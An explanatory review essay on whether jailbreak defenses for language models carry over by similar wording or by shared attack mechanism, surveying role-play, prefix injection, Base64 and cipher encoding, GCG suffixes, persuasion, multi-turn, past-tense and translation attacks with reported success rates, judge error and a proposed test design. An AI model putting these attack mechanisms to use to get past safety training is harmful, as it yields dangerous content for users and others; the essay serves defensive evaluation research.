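# Do jailbreak defenses generalize by semantic similarity or by shared attack mechanism?

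## What are jailbreak families, and what would it mean for a defense to carry over?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Researchers group jailbreaks that share a method or a template into attack families. Developers build defenses mostly from attacks they have already seen. A defense built on one family carries over to another to the extent that it also protects against that one. It might extend to prompts that resemble its training examples in wording and meaning, or it might extend to prompts that exploit the same weakness, even if they look different.

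### How a model learns to refuse

Language models learn to refuse late in training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. Much of that text comes from the internet, and the model picks up toxic material from it. Developers then fine-tune the model on example answers written by people. After that, people score or rank answers, and training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. The preference data reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the harmlessness part teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests. A model that refuses still has the knowledge it gained earlier, and it has also had a great deal of training in doing what users ask.

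*SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as an attack on a model M. The attacker takes a harmful request P that M would refuse, applies a transformation T, and submits T(P). The attack succeeds if a judge finds that the response, M(T(P)), fulfills P. The judge compares the response with P rather than T(P) because T may change the wording enough to hide the intent. Defenders face the same difficulty, since an attacker can apply almost any T to the same P.

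### The main families

Role-play jailbreaks ask the model to answer as a character who lacks its restrictions. One of the best known is AIM ("Always Intelligent and Machiavellian"), which the jailbreak-defense paper *TERM* (2026) includes among its test attacks. These prompts exploit the model's training to follow detailed instructions, including instructions about who to be. Refusal-suppression prompts forbid the words that refusals normally contain. This makes other kinds of answer more likely, and once a model has begun an answer, it tends to continue it.

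Encoding and translation attacks rewrite a request in another form without changing its meaning, such as a cipher, a language with little text online, or Base64 (a standard way of representing data as ordinary characters). They work when a model can read that form but hasn't learned to refuse requests written in it.

Optimized suffixes are strings of tokens that an algorithm generates and appends to a request. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the model's own gradients to keep swapping tokens in the suffix until the model is more likely to comply. The result usually reads as gibberish. GCG exploits the model's brittleness, since small, meaningless changes to the input can stop the model from refusing. AutoDAN also optimizes its prompts automatically but keeps them readable.

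Persuasion attacks use prompts based on strategies from social-science research, an approach that *PsychJail* (2026) traces to an earlier method called PAP. They exploit the model's helpfulness by making a harmful task look legitimate. Multi-turn attacks spread the task over a conversation, so that each message looks innocent and only the accumulated context reveals the purpose. These attacks still work on current products. Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco's researchers got biological-weapon information from major chatbots within five turns, with success rates as high as 88%.

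The boundaries between jailbreak families are partly subjective. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for systems that supervise language models, classes adversarial suffixes as obfuscation, along with encodings and rare languages. Xu and colleagues group GCG with AutoDAN because both use signals from inside the model. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates the two because AutoDAN starts from human-written jailbreaks and GCG does not. *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (2026) also warns that methods under one heading may work quite differently even though they share an objective. So a claim that a defense "generalizes to a new family" depends on who defined the families and whether they grouped attacks by appearance, production method or the weakness exploited.

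Attackers also mix families. For *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) working against deployed safeguards. Nineteen used ciphers, and the other nine used techniques such as role-play, injected instructions and suffixes. Some of the 28 combined several techniques in one prompt.

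### Two ways for safety training to fail

Discussions of mechanisms usually start with *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed that jailbreaks succeed through two failure modes.

In competing objectives, a model's tendency to follow instructions or continue text overrides its tendency to refuse. Their example is prefix injection, where the prompt tells the model to begin its answer with a particular enthusiastic phrase. The model follows this instruction because it is harmless, and refusals rarely come after such an opening in the text it was trained on. The attack succeeded on 22% of 32 harmful requests to GPT-4. When the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, success fell to 6%, which is decent evidence that the attack depends on the particular opening. Some current models still have a closely related weakness. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026),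 in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they wrote the opening of its answer themselves.

In mismatched generalization, a model understands a form of input that its safety training never covered. Base64 is the standard example. GPT-4 had learned the encoding during pretraining, and it answered 34% of the harmful requests in Base64. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3% and usually could not understand the text. The more capable model was more vulnerable, as expected if the attack works by reaching abilities that safety training missed.

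Role-play, refusal suppression and persuasion fit mostly under competing objectives, and encoding and translation under mismatched generalization. Optimized suffixes don't fit well under either. Peláez-González and colleagues add a third weakness, lack of robustness, for areas of harmful content where safety training had too few examples to hold up against small perturbations. They also add a category of mixed attacks for prompts that exploit more than one weakness. Multi-turn attacks can exploit any of these weaknesses.

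Some caution about the two modes is warranted, because Wei and colleagues inferred the causes from the behavior of proprietary models, without access to their weights or training data. Their strongest attacks also combined several techniques, so these attacks can't be assigned to a single mechanism. Prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 together succeeded on 56% of requests against GPT-4, while none of them alone exceeded 34%, and a longer combination reached 94%.

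### Defenses, and how to score them

Five kinds of defense matter here. Refusal training fine-tunes the model with examples or rewards to decline harmful requests. Adversarial training exposes the model to attacks, or to worst-case changes in its inputs or activations (the vectors of numbers it computes while processing text), so that it learns to resist them. A guard classifier is a separate model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Activation-based detectors check the protected model's activations for signs of an attack. Response-based defenses evaluate the model's output and make little or no use of how the user worded the request.

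Developers increasingly run several of these defenses at once, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. This makes carry-over hard to observe, because when a layered system stops a new attack, an outsider cannot tell which layer stopped it or whether that layer had been exposed to the attack before.

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge scores as producing the harmful content. A defense carries over if it lowers that rate on a held-out family, which the defender used only for testing. The judge is usually another language model, and it can be wrong. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, checked their automated judge against 600 human-labeled attempts. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. A judge with error rates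 like these will tend to underestimate the attack success rate.

A low attack success rate means little by itself, since a model that refuses everything scores zero. Evaluations therefore also need to measure the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless prompts that a defense wrongly flags, and over-refusal, which is the model's own refusal of harmless requests, often ones that look harmful. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) argues that detectors should be judged by their detection rate on each attack family separately, at a strict limit on false positives. A detector can be good overall at ranking attacks above harmless prompts and still protect poorly at the thresholds a real product could tolerate, and an average over families can hide one that the detector hardly catches.

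### The two hypotheses as predictions

Suppose a developer trains a defense on harmful requests in Base64 and then tests it on the same requests in a cipher that replaces letters with emoji. The prompts look nothing alike, but both exploit mismatched generalization. The defense should fail on the emoji cipher if defenses carry over by similarity, and work if they carry over by shared attack mechanism.

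The opposite case, in which similarly worded prompts use different attack mechanisms, is equally informative. For example, two long role-play prompts might be nearly identical in wording, but one relies on the persona alone while the other wraps an encoded request in the story. A defense trained on the first prompt should stop both if it generalizes by semantic similarity, but should do much worse on the second if it generalizes by attack mechanism.

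Most casual evidence has neither structure. Wei and colleagues point to signs that Anthropic trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. The role-play prompt AIM succeeded on 75% of their requests against GPT-4 but on none against Claude v1.3. Base64 still worked on 38%, and one of the combinations on 84%. This shows that training against one family can leave others open, but not why. A Base64 string differs from a role-play script both in appearance and in the weakness it exploits, so both hypotheses predict the failure. Claude v1.3 also refused a harmless control request when it was wrapped in the role-play prompts, which suggests that the defense responds to the wrapping, though a single control prompt on a 2023 model is weak evidence.

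A shared mechanism label also doesn't guarantee that a defense against one attack will work against another. Mismatched generalization means that safety training did not cover some form of input, and training on Base64 may leave the emoji cipher as uncovered as before. For protection to carry over, the training has to teach something more general, such as refusing based on what a text means once decoded. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between failure modes and kinds of defense.

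### Why a defender should care

A defender can train only on known attacks, and there are many unknown ones. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organization, assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, largely from public sources, and calculated that valid combinations produce more than 100 million distinct prompts. If defenses generalize by semantic similarity, safety depends on training on a dense sample of possible prompts, and every new cipher or style of story makes the model vulnerable again. If they generalize by shared mechanism, a moderate number of well-chosen examples for each weakness could protect against attacks that nobody has written yet.

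FAR.AI's team rewrote public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected providers to patch widely shared prompts word for word, while "what transfers is the underlying mechanism". They did not test this by comparing the rewritten prompts with copied ones. If they are right, many deployed defenses have learned the surface form of attacks. Chu and colleagues offer some support for this, finding that attacks built from a few human-written seed prompts resemble one another and are easy to block, while methods that produce varied, natural-sounding prompts kept success rates above 15% with all eight tested defenses in place.

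An expert put together 500 combinations of jailbreak techniques for FAR.AI. Against Grok 4.5, 385 of them worked as universal jailbreaks, meaning that they succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one dangerous domain. None was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so strong protection against known techniques is achievable. But because the techniques were largely public, we can't tell from this result whether the defenses carry over or the developers had already trained on most of the list.

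False positives make the question more pressing. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way around Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier against it. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. Users will tolerate only so many false positives, and by August Anthropic had cut the same model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce them, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). If every variant of an attack requires a new classifier that lost as many benign requests, the total will exceed what users tolerate long before attackers run out of variants.

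## How can similar wording and a shared mechanism be told apart in a test?

A test can separate the two hypotheses only by using pairs of attacks that have similar wording but different mechanisms, or the same mechanism but different wording. The researcher trains a defense on one attack in the pair and measures how well it protects against the other. This requires a definition of similar wording, a way to decide which attacks share a mechanism, and an attack success rate that is comparable before and after training.

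### Three things called similarity

Two jailbreaks can be alike in surface form, in the harmful request they carry, or in the meaning of the whole prompt.

Surface form covers wording, language, format and length. It is easy to measure, for example by counting the words or character sequences that two prompts share. An English request and its Zulu translation share almost none.

The harmful request is what the attacker wants, without the packaging, so a Base64 string and a role-play script can carry the same request. Sometimes the packaging changes the request by accident. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-scored 11 attacks and found that some did much worse than their inventors had reported. Those attacks mostly restate the request, break it up or keep optimizing it, so the model may end up answering a different question from the original.

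The meaning of the whole prompt includes any story, persona or instructions around the request. Researchers usually measure it with text embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine between two embeddings u and v is u·v / (|u||v|). It equals 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and falls towards 0 as they diverge.

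These measures can give opposite answers. Suppose a role-play prompt has 400 words of story and a 15-word request. The story will dominate the embedding, so two unrelated requests in the same story will have similar embeddings, while the same request in two different stories will not. If prompts are encoded in Base64 and the embedding model can't decode them, cosine similarity will also mostly reflect surface form, in this case that the text is a string of odd characters.

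The similarity hypothesis is about how an attack presents a harmful request, so a fair test compares whole prompts and reports surface form separately. It also has to draw the harmful requests from the same topics for every attack, so that differences in topic don't distort the comparison.

### Three ways to assign a mechanism

The easiest method is to take a label from a published taxonomy, but the taxonomies disagree about more than GCG and AutoDAN. Chu and colleagues' *JailbreakRadar* puts PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies, in the same category as GCG because both use feedback to improve their prompts. Xu and colleagues' *SoK*, which sorts attacks into seven types by "dominant mechanism", separates them because GCG relies on signals from inside the model, while PAIR relies on a second model to do the writing. DrAttack, which hides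 a request behind harmless-looking synonyms, counts as obfuscation in one scheme and as a human-designed strategy in the other.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives each attack two labels. One describes how the attacker searches for a prompt, such as by trying many independent variants or adjusting to the target model's replies. The other describes the "carrier", or how the prompt packages the request: rewording, a story or role, a formal structure such as code, obfuscation, or a combination of these. Adding the carrier label helps because the search method reveals little about why the model complies. PAIR, for example, might produce a role-play prompt for one request and a persuasive one for another. But the carrier label still describes the prompt, so two attacks that share it will often have similar wording too, and a test built on such labels would confound similar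 wording with a shared mechanism.

Labels are even less reliable for attacks that mix mechanisms. For example, one attack that Chu and colleagues classify as obfuscation combines Base64 with instructions about the answer's opening and style. A defense that deals with either ingredient might stop the attack, so the result is weak evidence about which mechanism carried over. Such attacks are better left out of the main comparison.

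A researcher can also compare the activations that different attacks produce inside the model. If two attacks push the activations in the same direction, they may work in the same way. However, the result can depend on the layer. Xu and colleagues plotted the activations of successful prompts and found that in an early layer, each attack method formed its own cluster. In a deep layer, the jailbreaks all fell in one region, well away from harmless prompts. A researcher would conclude from the early layer that the attacks have different mechanisms, but from the deep layer that they share one. Activations also reflect wording, so two prompts may produce similar activations simply because they contain similar text.

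A causal intervention gives stronger evidence. The researcher changes only the supposed cause and checks whether the attack stops working. Wei and colleagues did a simple version of this by replacing the demanded opening phrase in prefix injection with a plain greeting. A researcher with access to a model's weights can instead edit the activations, for example by removing the component that an attack seems to add, and then check whether the same edit disables a second attack.

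Editing the model can mislead too. A crude edit may damage the model so badly that it stops giving useful answers to anything. Every successful jailbreak ends with the model not refusing, so an edit close to that step should affect all of them, including attacks that work by quite different mechanisms. Causal tests also take much more work than labeling, and Xu and colleagues mention them only as a direction for future research.

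### Measuring carry-over

Carry-over from attack A to attack B compares B's success rate before and after the defender trains on A:

carry-over from A to B = 1 − (success rate of B after training on A) / (success rate of B before training)

A value of 0 means training on A did nothing against B, 1 means it stopped B completely, and a negative value means B works better than it did before the training. The "defense success rate" in *SoK* has the same form, but doesn't require the defender to have trained on a different attack.

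In an invented example, attack B succeeds on 60% of requests before training on attack A and 15% after, so the carry-over is 1 − 15/60 = 0.75. Whether that is a lot depends on what training on B itself would achieve. If that would lower B's success rate to 6%, direct training gives 1 − 6/60 = 0.90, and training on A provides 0.75/0.90, or about 83%, of that protection. Without this comparison, an attack that resists all training would look like a failure of carry-over. The measure also depends on direction, since training on B may protect against A much less than training on A protects against B.

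Both success rates have to count attempts in the same way. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes an earlier study that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for GCG. For the 89% figure, a request counted as a success if a single response chosen from 392 was harmful, while GCG got one response per request. An attack that works 1% of the time on each attempt has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts. If a defense cuts B's success per attempt from 10% to 1%, the carry-over is 0.9 when measured on single attempts but about 0.02 when measured on 392. A study that reports only the single-attempt figure should say so, because the 392-attempt figure is closer to what a persistent attacker would experience.

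### The two-by-two design

The design crosses two factors: whether the training and test attacks have similar wording, and whether they share a mechanism. Each cell of the table describes one possible pair of attacks.

| | Same mechanism | Different mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar wording** | Two role-play scripts about a character with no restrictions, with different names and settings | Two versions of a classroom story. One forbids the teacher to refuse and states the request plainly. The other has no such rule and puts the request in a cipher |
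| **Different wording** | A one-line demand that the answer open with a set phrase, and a long role-play script | A long role-play script and a bare Base64 string |

The hypotheses make different predictions only for the pair of classroom stories and for the pairing of the set phrase with the role-play script. The other two pairs serve as reference points, since both hypotheses predict high carry-over between the two role-play scripts and low carry-over between the role-play script and the Base64 string.

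Both factors could matter, so it helps to estimate the size of each effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that carry-over is 0.9 between the two role-play scripts, 0.4 between the classroom stories, 0.7 between the set phrase and the role-play script, and 0.3 between the role-play script and Base64. Average carry-over is then 0.65 with similar wording and 0.50 with different wording, a gap of 0.15. The average is 0.80 with a shared mechanism and 0.35 without one, a gap of 0.45. In this example, mechanism would predict carry-over better than wording, but wording would still improve the prediction.

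The classroom pair is the hardest kind to build because the story itself might be an attack. A control prompt can check this by using the same story with the request in plain words and no rule against refusing. If the model refuses the control, the two attacks succeed because of the rule and the cipher. If it complies, the story alone is enough to make the attack succeed, and the two prompts share a mechanism.

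Low carry-over between the set phrase and the role-play script would also be hard to interpret. It could mean that mechanism is irrelevant, or that "competing objectives" is too broad a category.

Each cell needs several pairs, preferably with comparable success rates before training, because attacks with the same label can differ greatly in strength. Of the 11 attacks that Fang and colleagues class as obfuscation, two succeeded on 90% or more of requests against GPT-5.1, and at least one never succeeded. The pairs within each row should also be about equally similar in wording, or a leftover difference will look like an effect of mechanism.

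### Over-refusal and shared requests

A model that refuses everything scores a perfect carry-over of 1 in all four cells, and at least one fine-tuned model has ended up refusing nearly everything.

Milder over-refusal is harder to spot. A model trained on role-play attacks might learn to refuse any long story, which would look like excellent transfer between role-play families. The remedy is to put harmless requests into the same stories, personas and ciphers, and to report how often the model refuses them or, for a detector, to hold the false positive rate at the same low level throughout.

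A test can reward over-refusal if its list of "harmful" requests includes harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the 160 questions in JailbreakRadar were not harmful at all, including one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten questions about political activities and clearly would not for two, with the other seven borderline. Models had answered between 31% and 52% of the full list without any jailbreak. If a defense teaches a model to refuse harmless questions, the attack success rate drops and the drop counts as protection, although the model has only become less useful.

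Another problem arises when the training and test attacks contain the same harmful requests. The model may just learn to refuse those topics in any form. This would look like generalization from one attack to another, even though neither similar wording nor a shared mechanism caused it.

Removing exact duplicates can still leave similar requests in both the training and test sets. Chu and colleagues count 24 requests about bombs in AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests. If a researcher splits the list at random, some of these will almost certainly land on each side. Splitting by topic is safer. It also helps to test the defended model on the held-out attack with both familiar and unfamiliar requests. If protection is much better on the familiar ones, much of the apparent generalization comes from the topic.

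### Attacks that were already weak

A held-out attack can show that a defense carries over only if the attack worked without the defense. Fang and colleagues provide the best evidence on how often attacks fail to work. They had AI agents re-implement 30 published attacks, then ran them all on ten models, using the same AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge throughout. The newest of these models date from 2025, so the exact success rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the spread in those rates is still informative.

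| Model | Average success rate | Spread across the 30 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | No attack below 50%, several at 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | From 0% to 94%, with six attacks at 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 15 attacks at 0%, five at 20% or more, the highest at 82% |

Carry-over can't be calculated for half of the attacks on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, because they never succeed before training and the formula divides by that initial success rate. If a researcher reported only the success rates after training, these 15 attacks would look like perfect results for the defense, even though they had already failed without it. Carry-over is also unreliable when the initial rate is very low. If an attack succeeds on 2 of 50 requests before training and on 1 afterwards, its carry-over is 0.5, but one more success afterwards would have made it 0 and one fewer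 would have made it 1.

Averages over attacks hide this. GPT-OSS-120B has by far the lowest average attack success rate of the three models, yet an attack called Mousetrap, which gives the model steps for reconstructing a disguised request, succeeded 82% of the time. A researcher also cannot use one set of strong attacks for every model, because attacks that package the request in a formal structure succeeded on 65.2% of attempts against GPT-5.1 and on 2.1% against GPT-OSS-120B.

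Some attacks are weak only because someone implemented them badly. For five of the attacks, Fang and colleagues compared versions that their agents wrote from each attack's paper alone with versions that also drew on the inventors' code. The average success rate rose from 66.5% to 86.3% with the code, and one attack's rate rose by 48.6 percentage points. A defense tested on the weaker versions could appear to generalize only because the attacks were poorly implemented.

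In their conference slides, Fang and colleagues say that the attack success rate depends on the dataset, the model, the judge and the protocol. A study of whether a defense carries over to other attacks should hold all of these constant and change only the training. Even then, results on any fixed set of attacks will overstate how robust the defense is to attackers who adapt to it.

### Judge error

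Automatic judges can disagree widely about the same text. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) had two judges score the same 12 million responses from a small open-weight model. One counted 4.4% as successful jailbreaks and the other 0.3%. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recently released judges gave success rates about 30% apart for each of two models. Judges disagree partly about what counts as a success. Those in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) differed over answers that build the framework of an attack but leave out the harmful part, though they all agreed on the direction of the effect under study.

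Three studies from 2026 compared the HarmBench classifier's judgments with human labels, with varying results. The classifier is a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to recognize harmful answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found that it agreed with people on 88.3% of 400 responses. Huang and colleagues found 80.3% agreement on 330 responses, after removing outright refusals. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), its accuracy on answers to direct harmful requests was as low as 45% for one model and 58% for another.

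*A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 human labels, but only for responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This removes the easy refusals and leaves many cases that had already fooled one judge, so near-chance accuracy there doesn't imply near-chance accuracy overall. The human standards also differ. Its labelers counted partial compliance as harmful even if the content was wrong, whereas Huang and colleagues required a complete answer to the original question. Still, reported success rates are calculated from flagged responses, so errors among them affect those rates.

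Accuracy can also overstate how well a judge detects successful jailbreaks. Only 73 of Huang and colleagues' 330 responses were real successes, and one judge reached 78% accuracy without identifying any of them. Across the eight existing judges they tested, accuracy ranged from 29% to 81%, and the share of real successes caught ranged from 0% to 99%. Accuracy also depends on the language model the judge uses. StrongREJECT, a scoring method that checks for refusal and then rates how specific and convincing an answer is, reached 80.9% in their test and 93.0% when Mu ran it on the same dataset with a different model.

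JADES, the best performer in Mu's tests, splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of one dataset and 95.2% of the other, so good judges exist, although the JADES team also built the first dataset. Voting among weaker judges is not a reliable substitute, because the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were sometimes nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. According to *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), changes to a response that leave the harm in place can flip a verdict.

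How much does this distort carry-over? Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for a single success rate. If s is the true rate, c the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average:

measured rate = c × s + f × (1 − s)

In one example, two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models.

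In the earlier invented example, if the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts 10% of failures as successes, the formula turns attack B's 60% into 58%, its 15% after training on A into 22%, and its 6% after direct training into 14.8%. Carry-over from A falls from 0.75 to 0.62, and the figure for direct training falls from 0.90 to 0.74, because false positives keep every measured rate at 10% or higher. But carry-over divided by the direct-training figure is still 83%. The judge's error rates cancel out of this ratio as long as they stay constant, which is a good reason to report it.

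Carry-over comes out too high when the judge misses a larger share of successful attacks after training than before. Suppose training on A cuts B's true success rate from 60% to 30%, but the defended model now answers in an odd style, and the judge catches only 50% of its harmful answers instead of 90%. Ignoring false positives, the measured rate falls from 54% to 15%, and a true carry-over of 0.50 is measured as 0.72. Some defenses might well have this effect. *A Coin Flip for Safety* raises the possibility for circuit breakers, which train a model to produce garbled text when it starts on something harmful, but does not test it.

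Judging errors that vary with the type of attack are just as much of a problem in a two-by-two design. Xu and colleagues found that language-model judges often misclassify harmful content inside fiction and rely too much on words such as "sure". Role-play attacks produce a lot of fiction, and attacks that dictate the opening of an answer produce many answers containing "sure", so the judge's errors could correlate with the mechanisms the test is meant to compare.

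A researcher can check for this by having people relabel a sample of responses from every condition. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a controlled study of jailbreaks that use images, had a human annotator relabel 250 responses from four conditions, deliberately including many borderline cases. The annotator agreed with the judge on 80% of them. Using the human labels would have changed the success rates by −3.4 to +7.2 percentage points without reversing any of the main comparisons. A carry-over study would need such a sample from each cell before and after training.

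## Does refusal training cover the same request in another form?

In published tests, models that refuse a direct request often don't refuse it in the past tense, in Welsh, or split over several messages. If protection spreads to prompts with a similar meaning, refusal training should do best on requests like these, which change only in form.

### Why refusal training may learn the form

Supervised refusal training uses pairs of a harmful request x and a refusal y, usually some version of "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". Training adjusts the model to reduce

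loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the t-th token of the refusal and the sum runs over all its tokens. The loss is low when the model gives every token of the refusal a high probability. Developers mix in harmless requests with helpful answers so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

This loss trains the model to refuse without specifying why. If every harmful request in the training set is a short English command in the present tense, the rule "refuse if the answer would help someone do harm" fits the data, but so does "refuse short commands that mention bombs or hacking". In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) call this training signal under-specified and argue that it leads models to rely on superficial shortcuts.

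The refusals are repetitive too. Once a model has written "I'm sorry", the rest is easy to predict, so most of what it has to learn is when to start that way. In a small open-weight model, OLMo-2 1B, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found that the training signal from the first token of the refusals explained the direction in the model's activations that controls refusal. More varied openings could spread the learned change over more directions, which made refusal harder to remove by editing the activations. This is only indirect evidence about whether refusal carries over to reworded requests, because Labunets tested edits to the model rather than reworded prompts.

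In the later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own answers and a reward model trained on human preferences scores them. This makes the answers more varied, but the prompts still come only from the training set, and the scores don't explain what was right or wrong with an answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) criticizes standard safety training for making models infer the intended standard from large sets of labeled examples. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) argues that safety training generalizes less broadly than a model's capabilities.

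### The past-tense study

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn 100 harmful requests into questions about how people did such things in the past. They made 20 attempts per request and counted a success if any attempt got a harmful answer. They then repeated the experiment with the future tense. These are the success rates with GPT-4 as the judge:

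| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 (trained to resist GCG suffixes) | 23% | 98% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

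The 20 attempts account for only part of the jump, since a single past-tense attempt succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. The measured rate also depends on the judge. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's past-tense rate was 65% instead of 88%, though the rate still increased for every model.

We can't calculate the exact carry-over from direct to past-tense requests without the past-tense success rate on the same model before refusal training. If GPT-4o would have answered every past-tense request before that training, carry-over was 1 − 0.57 = 0.43 on a single attempt and 0.12 over 20 attempts. If it would have answered fewer, carry-over was lower.

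A comparison with GCG suggests that developers had been patching known attacks. GCG suffixes optimized on another model succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% to the newer GPT-4o. Under the same judge, the success rate of past-tense rewording rose from 47% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 65% on GPT-4o.

Fine-tuning on past-tense requests easily closed the gap. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. When these examples made up 2% of the training mix and the rest was ordinary conversations, the past-tense attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%, while over-refusal rose from 3% to 6%. At 5%, the attack's success rate fell to zero, but over-refusal reached 22%, and at 30%, over-refusal was 61%. They measured over-refusal on borderline requests about the same topics.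 Harmless questions about history would have been a harder test, because a model trained this way seems most likely to start refusing those.

Rewording a harmful request as a question about the past changes its meaning somewhat, because asking how people did something sounds more like curiosity than like a plan to do it. Sometimes the task changes too, as when a request to write a harmful post becomes a question about how others spread such messages. Summaries of o1's reasoning often included the possibility that a request was harmful, but the model still answered because the question was historical.

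The future-tense results also suggest that unfamiliar grammar isn't the whole explanation. If it were, the future tense might work about as well as the past tense, but it did worse on every model in the table. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that either the training data contained more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or the models treat the past as more benign. If the models do treat the past as more benign, the past tense works partly as persuasion, and the study is weaker evidence against generalization by similarity of meaning than it first appears.

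All ten models are from 2024 or earlier, and developers have had plenty of time to add past-tense examples. The attack still works on some recent image generators, though. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) tested Google's Nano Banana Pro, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and the older SD-XL. A single past-tense rewording succeeded about 34% of the time on average, and an adaptive version that revised the prompt after each reply succeeded 62% of the time. The paper's abstract gives higher adaptive rates, from 67% to 100% depending on the model, so the exact numbers are doubtful. Image generators also have different safeguards from chatbots, so these results are weak evidence of how current text models would do.

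### The same content in another structure

Translating a request or splitting it across messages changes its apparent purpose much less than changing its tense does. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) built their tests in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* around such changes. They pair inputs that are linked by a meaning-preserving transformation M, and call an AI system "M-link safe" if a safe response to one input in a pair guarantees a safe response to the other. They leave out jailbreaks based on competing objectives, which can greatly change the prompt's meaning.

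Researchers tested 4,136 disguised harmful instructions, sending each one both as a single message and spread over several. The average success rates over eight models were close, at 21.0% for single messages and 24.1% for several. But the requests that succeeded often differed between the two formats. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only when spread over several messages, and 8.3% worked only as a single message. When the prompt asked GPT-4 to answer in Welsh, 58% of single-message attacks succeeded, compared with 4% of those spread over several messages.

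Some of this mismatch is probably chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs. The single messages were also already disguised attacks, so the experiment compares one attack with another rather than with a plain request.

The image experiments do include the plain request. Broomfield and colleagues wrote 500 harmful instructions as ordinary text, as a picture of text, and as several pictures that each showed part of the text. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave harmful answers to 3% of the plain requests and 72% of the single pictures. GPT-4o did so for 10% of the plain requests and 50% of the sets of pictures that also used a color code. They scored leniently, counting any sign of engagement with the harmful request as a success, but they used the same standard for every version.

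Translation gave mixed results:

| Model | English | Welsh | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 6% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 24% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 18% | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Some of the zeros for Gemini, which look like complete carry-over from English, may instead reflect poor comprehension. Overall, the models properly understood only about 45% of the translated text instructions and about 3% of those in pictures.

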